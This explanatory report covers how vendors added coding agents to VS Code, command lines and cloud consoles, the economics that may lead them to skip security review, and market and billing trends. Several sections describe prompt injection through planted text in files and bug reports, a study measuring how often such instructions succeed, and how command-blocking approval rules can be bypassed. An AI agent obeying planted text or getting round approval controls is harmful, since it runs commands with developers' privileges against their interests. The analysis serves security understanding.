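# Why software vendors add AI agents to established developer tools, and how their incentives shape security review

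## What changes when an agent is added to an editor, a command line or a cloud console?

A coding agent is an AI model that does programming tasks by choosing and taking actions itself, such as editing files or running commands. Since 2025, software companies have added agents to code editors, command lines, and the websites where developers manage rented servers. Developers already kept these programs open all day. The base software is the original program, without the agent. Much of what an agent can do comes from the permissions that the base software and its user already had.

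### What developers already had

An integrated development environment, or IDE, is a code editor that can also run and debug code. Microsoft makes Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and the older Visual Studio, JetBrains makes a family of editors for different programming languages, and the Eclipse Foundation maintains the open-source Eclipse. A command-line interface, or CLI, takes typed commands instead of clicks, and developers use it to run tests, install packages and publish code. A cloud console is the website where a cloud provider's customers start servers, read logs and change settings. The best-known consoles belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

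Editors, command lines and cloud consoles were powerful before AI agents were added to them. A terminal command runs under the account of the person who typed it, so it can normally read whatever that person can read, including stored keys that open other services. An editor runs under the same account, and some of its ordinary features execute code that comes with a project. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists tasks, debugging and workspace settings among them. For that reason, VS Code has a trust setting for each project folder and opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. In a cloud console, the provider holds the permissions. Each signed-in person has an identity with a list of allowed operations, which for an administrator may include deleting a database.

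In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan describe developers' machines as a long-recognized weak point, because developers need elevated privileges and the freedom to add outside components. Agents let software use those existing privileges without a person choosing each step.

### From suggestions to actions

On 29 June 2021, GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, opened a technical preview of Copilot, which it had developed with OpenAI (GitHub, 2021). Copilot suggested whole lines or functions as the developer typed. GitHub later added chat, then edits across several files at once. Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot is Getting Agentic* quotes a statement by Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive at the time, that describes this progression, with agents as the latest step. Before agents were added, a person still ran the code.

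GitHub released Copilot agent mode as a public preview in the test edition of VS Code on 6 February 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Writing for the VS Code team, Nikolic (2025) explained in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* that the agent works out which files are relevant, proposes edits and terminal commands, watches the results and tries again until it has finished. On 3 April, GitHub began rolling agent mode out to the stable edition, with support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data (GitHub, 2025). The agent connects through an MCP server, a program that might give it access to a database or a bug tracker. With MCP, users could widen the agent's tool access (the actions it may take and the files, accounts and networks it can reach) well beyond what Microsoft had built in.

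The main command-line agents were new programs that ran in the terminal developers already used. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, followed by OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June.

Cloud consoles gained agents at about the same time. Amazon Q Developer, the assistant in the AWS console, had answered basic questions and given guidance. From 2 June 2025 it could also break a question into steps and choose among the APIs of more than 200 AWS services, according to AWS's *Introducing agentic capabilities for Amazon Q Developer Chat* (2025). In February 2026 AWS moved the assistant's icon into the console's navigation bar to make it easier to reach from anywhere in the console (*Amazon announces generative AI-based artifacts in Amazon Q Developer*, 2026). Microsoft's Azure portal had offered a Copilot for more than a year, but it left parts of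 Azure operation uncovered, as Sanfilippo noted in *Azure Copilot Agents Simplify Azure Operation, Optimization* (2025). In November 2025 Microsoft announced six agents to extend it, for migration, deployment, optimization, observability, resiliency and troubleshooting. Customers had to sign up for the preview.

During 2026, the products moved toward letting agents work longer with fewer interruptions. The February release of VS Code let users turn off approvals by typing a single command, though GitHub (2026) suggested also restricting what the terminal could reach. At its re:Invent conference at the end of November, AWS announced Kiro Crews, a shared workspace where coding agents learn from one another's mistakes (Wheatley, *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, 2026). AWS also presented agents as a new type of cloud customer and introduced Greenlight,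 a service meant to keep them within bounds (Hof, *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*, 2026).

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt. Nikolic wrote that in the original version of Copilot's agent mode, the prompt contained the developer's request, a summary of the project's structure, facts about the machine such as its operating system, and a description of each tool the model could call. The model can act only by replying with a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

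Anthropic uses this same request as an example in its documentation. The model first calls a tool to run the project's tests with "npm test", and three fail. It then reads auth.ts and the matching test file. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes a typical session in which the model then edits the source files and reruns the tests. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

An approval prompt is a dialog that asks the user to allow an agent's action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, reading a file doesn't trigger a prompt, but editing it or running the tests does. The dialog for the test command, which Anthropic reproduces, shows the command with a short description and offers four answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about this command; yes, and switch to automatic mode; and no. The second answer saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same repository, but permission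 to edit files expires when the session ends.

The dialog gives less protection than it appears to, because "npm test" runs whatever test script the project defines, and the dialog doesn't show the code that script runs. A developer who chose the second answer on the first run will see no prompt on the next one, even if the agent has changed the code in between.

Those tests run with the developer's permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can do anything the user can do from the command line. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* explains that if the session runs on a remote machine, the relevant credentials are those available on that machine.

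Many sessions also no longer start in manual mode. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. VS Code still starts in manual mode, but Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes several ways to bypass the approval dialog. Common read-only commands run without approval. Users can let a language model judge each call, or allow everything. Sessions in a worktree, a separate copy of the project, always run with everything allowed. In February 2025, the terminal tool required approval, and Nikolic still listed automatic approval of chosen commands as a feature to build.

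A request in a cloud console follows the same loop with different tools. When a user asks why a payment function is returning errors, Amazon Q gathers the logs, examines the function's configuration and permissions, checks connected services and looks for recent changes. It uses the user's identity to do this. AWS explains that Q can list storage buckets on request if the user has permission both to list them and to let Q pass requests along. Administrators can limit Q to certain operations or regions. Azure's agents are also restricted to the user's role, and Microsoft says users must explicitly confirm any change before it is made.

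Giving an agent the user's permissions is a design choice, though. AWS sells another agent that investigates operational problems, and AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* separates what a person may do with the agent from what the agent itself may access.

### Why planted text matters more as tool access grows

To fix a test, an agent may read documentation, error messages, web pages or a bug report, much of it written by strangers. An attacker can plant text in this material to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection.

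Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models don't allow such a fix. A developer's request and a stranger's bug report reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training the model to favor the real instructions or by marking outside material as data. But David C thinks the risk may never be removed completely, and that designers should therefore limit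 what a model can do when an attack succeeds. If the model can call tools, designers should plan for any damage an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

If something had misled the 2021 version of Copilot, it would have shown the developer a bad suggestion. An agent with a terminal can run a bad command under the developer's account, and one with an MCP connection can also act on the connected service. Malicious software packages could already do this kind of harm, but they had to contain working code, while an injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence.

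Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, measured how often instructions planted in a file of coding guidelines worked. They gave the agent a normal task and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 planted instructions and several combinations of editor, model and project, the success rate ranged from 41% to 84%. They tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so the figures describe the first year of these features better than today's versions.

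Approval prompts are meant to let users catch harmful commands, but Microsoft itself warns of approval fatigue, in which people who approve command after command stop reading them. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention, because it uses the operating system to restrict the files and networks a command can reach. VS Code has a sandbox in preview for macOS and Linux, but it leaves outbound network access open unless the user blocks it, and it doesn't cover the editor's built-in file tools.

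A stricter rule, which David C takes from an online discussion among developers, is that a model should have no more privileges than whoever wrote the text it is processing. This would make a coding agent less useful, because it could no longer run the tests after reading a stranger's bug report.

Vendors have to decide which attacks their products should withstand and which they leave to the user, a division set out in a threat model. In *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, GitLab lists prompt injection, data theft and the misuse of exposed credentials as possible threats because its agents run without isolation on the user's machine, and it tells users to review each action carefully before approving it. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as a convenience, not a security boundary. Anthropic gives a similar warning about rules that block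 particular commands, because the same program can be started in another way.

Such wording affects what counts as a defect. If a vendor calls a feature a convenience, it can answer a report that the feature was bypassed by saying it never promised a security barrier. Acknowledged flaws usually receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues cite CVEs for Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, several of which describe very similar flaws.

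### Old software with an agent, and products built around one

Copilot in VS Code and Amazon Q in the AWS console were added to software that already had a permission system and users with established habits. Cursor and Claude Code were designed around AI from the start. This difference affects why a company ships an agent, but it doesn't reliably show whether the underlying code was designed for one. Anysphere built Cursor from VS Code's open-source code, so it inherited many features that Microsoft had designed for human users. AWS did the same with Kiro, its agent-centered editor, according to Enterprise DNA.

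VS Code now runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents alongside Copilot. These two companies' agents cannot enforce the central controls that a company's administrators set for Copilot, so VS Code disables the agents where those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

AWS is withdrawing its agent from other companies' editors and moving developers to Kiro, while keeping Amazon Q in its own console. It had offered Q Developer as a plug-in for VS Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains and Eclipse. AWS argued in its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* that developers now need an environment made for agents, and it directed them to Kiro. It reserved the latest coding models for Kiro, closed the plug-ins to new sign-ups on 15 May 2026, and will end support for them on 30 April 2027.

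## What are the competing explanations, and what would each predict?

In their documentation, GitLab and Microsoft now warn users about prompt injection, yet during 2026 vendors let agents do more with fewer interruptions. Long before coding agents existed, economists studied why companies sell software they could have made safer, and much of their answer concerns who bears the losses when it fails.

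### The economics of insecure software

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, recalled in *Security Economics* that people often trace the field of security economics to *Why Information Security is Hard*, a paper he gave in December 2001. The paper begins with fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. US banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

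*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) attributes the difference to British bank staff, who knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously and so became lazy. A company's security budget is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects its customers.

Anderson concluded that problems are likely wherever the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. Users can be in that position too. Around 2000, attackers were taking over home computers and using them to flood websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might spend $100 to protect their own machines, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. A developer who lets an agent run unchecked may likewise be risking data that belongs to an employer or its customers.

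Buyers could correct the problem by paying more for safer products, if they could recognize them. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show what happens when they can't. In a dollar version of his example, owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car 50% more, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so all the cars have the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

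Anderson and Moore argue that software markets suffer from the same lack of information as Akerlof's used-car market, although software markets don't collapse as his does. Buyers have no reason to trust vendors' claims about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. The problem is worse for software in one respect, because a vendor often doesn't know how secure its own product is, while Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad.

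Akerlof described some ways that markets deal with buyers' uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, and companies often attach an old brand to a new product to reassure people. Agents in VS Code and the AWS console carry that kind of reassurance, but it protects customers only if they can leave, which is hard for people who have built their work around a product. Independent certification might help, but Anderson warned that vendors who choose and pay their own evaluator will look for a lenient one.

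Some software companies also have a good commercial reason to hurry. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, it often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers find it hard to switch once they have settled on a product. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so entering early is valuable. Anderson considered it perfectly rational in many such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Coding agents fit this account only partly. MCP becomes more useful as more products support it, but VS Code users can now run Anthropic's or OpenAI's agent without changing editors, so switching agents is fairly easy.

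*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the choice between fixing bugs before release and patching them afterward. A carmaker has to repair every recalled car separately, but a software company can write a patch once and copy it to all its customers for almost nothing. A vendor with a large market therefore has reason to release early with more bugs and fix them later. When two companies compete, the one offering customers more value releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then spends more on patches. Its customers may still be better off because they get the product sooner and receive better support.

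Patches help less when the first incident does lasting damage. A vendor can patch a coding agent to stop the next attack, but the patch can't restore a deleted database or make a stolen key secret again.

### A rule for skipping a review

Suppose a vendor has finished an agent feature and must decide whether to hold it back for a security review. If the vendor cares only about profit, it skips the review when

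d > λ × Δp × H

Here d is the profit the vendor would lose by delaying, and Δp is how much the review would reduce the chance of a serious incident. H is the total harm the incident would cause, and λ is the vendor's share of that harm, from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is the average loss the review would save the vendor. The rule leaves out the reviewers' wages, which would make skipping the review even more attractive.

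The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an incident would cause $50 million of harm, and a review would cut its chance from 5% to 3%. On average, the review would prevent $1 million of harm. If the vendor would pay for a tenth of the harm, the review is worth $100,000 to it. The delay would cost it $300,000, so it skips the review. The vendor would do the review if its share of the harm, λ, were above 0.3.

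λ covers everything the vendor ends up paying, including compensation, refunds and the profit from customers who leave. Contracts and courts determine part of it, and buyers' reactions determine the rest. For a small company it also has a ceiling. An uninsured startup with $5 million in assets can't pay more than a tenth of a $50 million loss, whatever a court orders.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models companies that deploy AI agents and pay for only a fraction of the harm those agents cause. Each company adds checks until another would cost as much as the company's share of the harm it would prevent. As that share approaches zero, companies stop checking. Careful suppliers then leave the market because buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, as in Akerlof's model of used cars. The vendor of a coding tool is one step further from the harm than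 the companies in this model, which use the agents themselves. A bank may have strong reasons to check what its coding agent does but no way to see how carefully the vendor reviewed the agent.

Δp can be small even when a review is thorough. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds one of them. A defender with 10 million hours finds far more, but Anderson put the chance that these include the attacker's bug at 10%, and the stated rates imply about 1%. Hunting for individual bugs achieves little in a large product. Removing a whole class of bugs, or leaving less code that needs protecting, helps much more. Restricting an agent's tool access works in a similar way, so a review that can change the design has a larger Δp than one that can only report bugs.

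Fast patching also makes Δp smaller, because the review then prevents only the incidents that would have happened before the patch. If this halved Δp to one point in the example, the break-even λ would double to 0.6.

### Why the vendor's cost of delay is not society's

In the example, the review prevents $1 million of harm and costs the vendor $300,000. Skipping it would be wasteful if society's cost of delay equaled the vendor's, but society's could be smaller or larger.

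Suppose $220,000 of the vendor's loss is profit that a rival gains when customers switch. Society as a whole doesn't lose that money, so only $80,000 counts. But d also leaves out what users would have gained from having the feature sooner, beyond what they would have paid for it. If waiting costs users $150,000, the delay costs society $230,000 and the review is worth doing. If the feature is so useful that waiting costs them $1.5 million, the delay costs society $1.58 million, and releasing without the review is better for society. (Both sums assume that customers who switch aren't exposed to the same danger in the rival's product.)

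Vendors can also wait too long to release software. In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang found that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. Presumably the monopolist sells to fewer customers than would be ideal, so it spreads the cost of patches over fewer of them. The result might not hold when bugs mainly harm people who never bought the software.

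### Five explanations

In the example, the vendor would do the review if λ or Δp more than tripled, or if d fell below $100,000. Competition and user demand both raise d, weak liability lowers λ, and inexperience affects the vendor's estimate of Δp. We can't tell which of these explanations is right just from the fact that the vendor skipped the review. Ordinary engineering mistakes can also occur without any decision to skip a review.

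Competition raises d, because customers who can't get a feature from one vendor may get it from another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers who delay a model for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Much of this cost would disappear if every vendor had to do the review. In the example, the $220,000 wouldn't go to a rival, so d would fall to $80,000, which is less than the review is worth to the vendor.

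Competition also affects when vendors add security. While a company is trying to make its platform dominant, it needs outside developers to build for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson and Moore observe that platform vendors commonly ignore security at this stage and later add too much of it to lock customers in. VS Code's restrictions on other companies' agents slightly resemble this later use of security, but Microsoft also has a clear security reason for them.

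Competition can also improve safety. In Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost these firms money, so a firm with a safer system has lower costs and can take business from the others. Each firm generally spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But stronger competition also shrinks the firms' profits, which can reduce their safety spending. The company that supplies the model may spend too little on safety because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the value of its safety work.

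Tsoy assumes that firms pay for their own accidents and that safety work costs money but doesn't delay a release. In the rule, this means λ is substantial and d is zero. Coding tools may differ on both counts. Competition should weaken security review most where the vendor pays for little of the harm and a delay is costly.

User demand also raises d, because a vendor loses more by holding back something people want. It raises the benefit users get from an early release too. A vendor without rivals would still have reason to hurry, and making every vendor wait would leave users worse off in the meantime. Anderson and Moore note that consumers generally reward new features and being first to market. But high sales don't prove that developers accept the danger, because buyers who can't see a risk haven't chosen it. Better evidence would come from developers who understand the danger, have a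 safer option, and still choose broad access.

Weak liability lowers λ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Responsibility for harm from a coding agent can be hard to assign even when the cause is clear. The attacker planted the malicious text, one company trained the model, another built the editor, and the user may have approved the action.

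The vendor's share of the cost of defects also varies between products. According to *Patching the Cloud* (2015), it is larger when the vendor runs the software for its customers than when customers run it themselves. If weak liability is the main problem, vendors should review agents in cloud consoles more carefully than agents in editors and command lines. But an incident in a cloud account may also do more harm, which would have the same effect on review. A better test would follow one product before and after a new law or contract made its vendor pay more of the cost.

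Inexperience makes vendors underestimate Δp. If the vendor in the example would have to pay 40% of the harm, the review is worth $400,000 to it, more than the delay costs. But if the vendor thinks the review would cut the chance of an incident by only one percentage point, it values the review at $200,000 and mistakenly skips it. Even a company with decades of security experience can make this error, because a model that reads strangers' text and then runs commands was new to everyone.

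A vendor that skipped a review by mistake should change its behavior after an incident, whether its own or a competitor's. If it skipped the review because λ was low, it has no financial reason to change. Inexperience is also a weaker explanation once a vendor has described the attack in its own manual.

The fifth explanation is ordinary engineering mistakes. Programmers have always left flaws in new code, so some flaws in agent products may have nothing to do with agents. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) collected 24 CVEs for MCP software disclosed through February 2026. In 18 of them, the software failed to check outside input properly before using it, a mistake much older than language models. Eleven of the 24 were in MCP servers, and attackers could generally exploit these directly, with no AI model involved. Good incentives can't prevent every such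 flaw because, as Anderson and Moore point out, a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer.

The sample is small and may be tilted toward coding errors, since a way to bypass a setting that the vendor calls a convenience may never receive a CVE. The researchers also found four cases of inadequate access control, where they saw a pattern of developers putting off security to make setup easier. Competition or user demand could explain that pattern at least as well as carelessness. Even a failure to check input raises a question about incentives, because a standard review should catch many of these errors. If other new software from the same vendors has similar flaws at a similar rate, the flaws in agent products don't need a special explanation.

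### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations can apply to the same release. A vendor might hurry because of a rival, underestimate a flaw, and expect its users to bear most of the loss. A vendor that answers a security report by saying the risk is the user's responsibility may be avoiding a cost, but it might say the same about an option that users had asked for. Anderson and Moore cite research in which vendors fixed flaws faster after public disclosure. This fits the weak-liability explanation, since publicity gives a vendor more to lose by ignoring a flaw, but a vendor might also hurry because attackers can now read about the flaw.

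How vendors behave after an incident may distinguish the explanations better. If inexperience is the problem, vendors should learn from the incident. If competitive pressure is the problem, they should be willing to slow down when their rivals do too. If liability is the problem, little should change until vendors pay for more of the damage.

| Explanation | Who has flaws | How vendors answer reports | What happens after incidents | What would count against it |
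|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition raises d | Vendors in close races, especially in features released soon after a rival's | They make quick fixes that keep the feature available and postpone redesigns | Vendors slow down only if rivals do, and add stronger controls once their position is secure | Vendors without close rivals release features just as hastily |
| User demand raises d and users' benefit | Products that give agents the broadest access, whoever makes them | They add warnings or settings but keep the option | Informed users keep broad access or ask for it back | Users who understand the risk choose narrower access when vendors offer it |
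| Weak liability lowers λ | Products whose failures mostly hurt users or outsiders, and startups with few assets | They call the risk the user's responsibility, and act faster once a report is public | Little changes until courts, contracts or lost sales make vendors pay | Vendors that pay most of the damage review their products no more carefully |
| Inexperience makes vendors underestimate Δp | New vendors and first versions, including those of established companies new to agents | They accept the report, fix the flaw and look for similar ones | That kind of flaw becomes rarer, at other vendors too | Vendors keep releasing a kind of flaw that they have already documented |
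| Ordinary engineering mistakes | All vendors, at about the same rate as in their other new software | They treat the flaw as a normal bug, with a CVE and a patch | The particular bug disappears, but similar ones keep turning up | Agent features have many more flaws than comparable features, or most flaws depend on a model following planted text |

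## What do vendors gain by adding agents to products they already sell?

An agent can be worth money to a software vendor in four ways. It can keep existing customers from leaving, and the vendor can charge for it. The vendor can also learn from how people use it, and may eventually stop buying AI models from another company. All four raise d, the profit a vendor loses by holding a feature back for security review.

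### How Microsoft lost its lead

In November 2025, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company's share of the market for AI coding tools had fallen from "near 100%, or certainly way above 50%" to less than 25% in a year. They were speaking in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Dylan Patel estimated that these tools were earning about $500 million a year at the end of 2024, all of it from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. By late 2025, he said, they were earning $5–6 billion a year, and most of that went to Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other newcomers.

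Dwarkesh Patel put Copilot's revenue at around $1 billion a year, about the same as Claude Code's and Cursor's, so it had roughly doubled while Microsoft's market share collapsed. Nadella didn't dispute the figures. He said Microsoft had "no birthright" to the market, but that a decent share of a very large market can be worth more than most of a small one. He pointed out that Microsoft has a smaller share of cloud computing than it once had of server software, but its cloud business is far bigger.

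He also said that Microsoft's existing products bring users to Copilot. GitHub was gaining about one developer a second, and 80% of them ended up using some part of Copilot simply because it was there. Some of its code-review agents are on by default. A startup can't reach users so cheaply. But a flaw in a default feature also reaches people who never chose to use an agent, which increases H, the total harm an incident would cause.

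Developers who prefer a rival's agent can still be Microsoft's customers. Nadella compared Agent HQ, which GitHub had announced the week before, to cable TV. One subscription would include agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cognition and others, and GitHub would supply the interface for directing them and checking their work. If this works, Microsoft earns money whichever agent developers choose and loses less by releasing its own agent late.

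Agents also threaten companies that sell other kinds of software. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. A customer who gets an agent from another company might use it to replace the vendor's product.

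### Who gets the money

*2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) estimated in November that companies were spending $34 billion a year on AI coding. The AI labs' own coding agents accounted for $24 billion of that, up from $1 billion a year earlier, while the rest of the market nearly tripled to $10 billion. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the labs' agents as Claude Code and Codex, with a combined 70% of the market. Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

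Menlo combined a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers with its own estimates of what individual vendors earn. Yue (岳, 2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that the totals are annual rates as of September, so companies won't necessarily have spent $34 billion during 2026. Such estimates also depend heavily on what the analyst counts. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for the size of the AI market in 2025, ranging from Menlo's $37 billion to the research firm Gartner's forecast of $1.478 trillion. Menlo's new report gives $33 billion for the same year.

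*State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), from Amplifying, which has no declared stake in these companies, finds a similar concentration when measuring work instead of money. It counts public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) that carry an agent's mark. By the end of November it had found 225.8 million, 83% of them from Claude Code. But that percentage counts commits and pull requests together, which makes agents hard to compare, because Claude Code produces about 45 commits for every pull request and Codex's commits carry no mark at all.

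Pull requests make a fairer comparison. Of the roughly 13.2 million that Amplifying counts across seven agents, it attributes 5.1 million to Codex and 4.2 million to Claude Code, or about 71% together. That is close to Menlo's 70%, but the match is partly luck, since Menlo estimates corporate spending and Amplifying counts public activity, much of it by hobbyists. The Claude Code figure is also the least certain of the seven. Still, the same two companies account for most of the total in both sources, and Amplifying has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

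Neither source has much information about Copilot. Microsoft sells it mostly to companies whose code is private and doesn't publish Copilot's revenue, although Amplifying reports 4.7 million paid users. Amplifying also reports that pull requests from Copilot's coding agent fell from 43,000 a week in early May to 170 in late November. It treats the decline as real, but pull requests from Google's Jules fell to nine a week over the same period. Two such sudden drops look more like a change in how the agents label their work.

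Microsoft does better in surveys of companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior managers at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* and found that GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding tool among them. The three researchers work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, so its only stake in Copilot's success is through OpenAI's ties to Microsoft. In another survey, of about 500 respondents, by March 2026 48% of companies were using Claude and planned to continue, up from 21% a year earlier but still behind OpenAI at 56%. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports that the survey firm credited much of Claude's rise to coding assistants.

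Surveys of customer numbers and surveys of spending can easily produce different results. A company might buy Copilot for all its developers at a fixed price, then spend ten times as much on Claude Code for the few hundred who run it all day. Menlo Ventures attributes 96% of coding revenue to companies built around AI, which leaves about $1.4 billion for established vendors, presumably including Microsoft.

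### Charging for activity

Selling software to one more customer used to cost almost nothing. With AI, the vendor pays for computing time on every request, and an agent makes many requests to finish one task. Dylan Patel told Nadella that this cost "completely breaks" the usual business model of subscription software.

In an invented example, a vendor charges $20 a month and a developer uses $5 of computing for code suggestions, so the vendor keeps $15. If the developer starts running agents every afternoon and uses $60 of computing, the vendor loses $40. Usage-based billing charges for the amount of AI work done, so at a price 25% above cost, the vendor would bring in $75 and again keep $15. Vendors can also combine flat fees with usage-based billing. Nadella described coding subscriptions as a right to a certain amount of use, with higher tiers for people who need more.

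Usage-based billing lets vendors increase revenue without adding customers. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) describes companies moving from buying access for employees to paying for work that agents perform. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst explains that customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps, which uses more tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, agents now account for 80% of tokens. Agent use there has grown 37-fold since February 2026, while direct use by people has grown fivefold, according to Menlo Ventures.

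Cursor moved most of its customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and some faced steep price increases at renewal. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, describes a consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 for 800 licenses. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, then settled for $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva faced increases of about five times. Sanofi's chief digital officer said he might leave Cursor because he could get a better deal on Claude Code.

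Companies that leave Cursor don't necessarily spend less, though. The consulting firm expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million this year, after paying it almost nothing in 2025. By June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) was describing corporate "sticker shock" over AI as a danger to Anthropic's revenue.

High revenue doesn't guarantee high profit either, because model costs rise with it. Cursor's gross margin was negative for a time, meaning the service cost more to provide than customers paid for it. Dotan (2025) reports in *Microsoft Fumbled Its Lead in AI Coding* that GitHub had also accepted losses on Copilot to attract users. GitHub employees complained that executives couldn't decide whether they wanted more users or more profit.

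Anthropic doesn't have to buy models from a rival, but it still has to pay for the computing to run its own. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter, mainly because Anthropic had to rent expensive computing at short notice. The figure includes more than the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much Claude Code earns. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter.

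The way a vendor charges could affect how much it restricts its agent. Under a fixed price, an agent that works all night costs the vendor money, so the vendor has a reason to limit it. Under usage-based billing, the same agent earns the vendor money, and every approval prompt that waits for a sleeping developer delays revenue. Checking each action for danger with a second model also uses computing time, which customers may not want to pay for. But customers who are already unhappy with their bills won't welcome an agent that wastes tokens, which should restrain vendors somewhat. No memo or staff account shows that billing led any vendor to remove approval prompts, and developers have their own reasons for disliking the prompts.

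### A supplier becomes a rival

Cursor's relationship with Anthropic shows why a vendor might want its own model. In *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese-language history of Cursor, Bao (鲍) cites an employee who knew the figures as saying that Cursor once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Employees called the relationship "weird". Each company needed the other, but Anthropic was also building a competing product.

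Bao reports that before releasing Claude Code, Anthropic's executives privately assured Cursor's managers that it was more a research project than a major commercial effort. By February 2026, Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor. Much of this account relies on people at Cursor, and Anthropic's executives might remember the assurances differently. They might also have been sincere, and changed their plans when Claude Code sold well.

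In July 2025, Dotan called Cursor's reliance on Anthropic's models a big vulnerability. Two leading developers of Claude Code had recently left Anthropic for Cursor, then returned within weeks. Anthropic had also cut off another coding startup, Windsurf, while it was negotiating a sale, so Cursor had to worry about losing access to Anthropic's models as well as losing customers.

On 5 January 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent company-wide meeting and told employees that Cursor had to build its own models. Cursor started from Kimi, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and developed a family of coding models called Composer. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, which was released in May.

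Nadella had described this strategy in Patel's interview two months before the meeting. He argued that a company that controls the software around a model collects data from its use, and can combine that data with an open model to build its own. He expected both Cursor and Microsoft to do this. If a lab spends heavily on a better model, others might then soon be able to offer something nearly as good.

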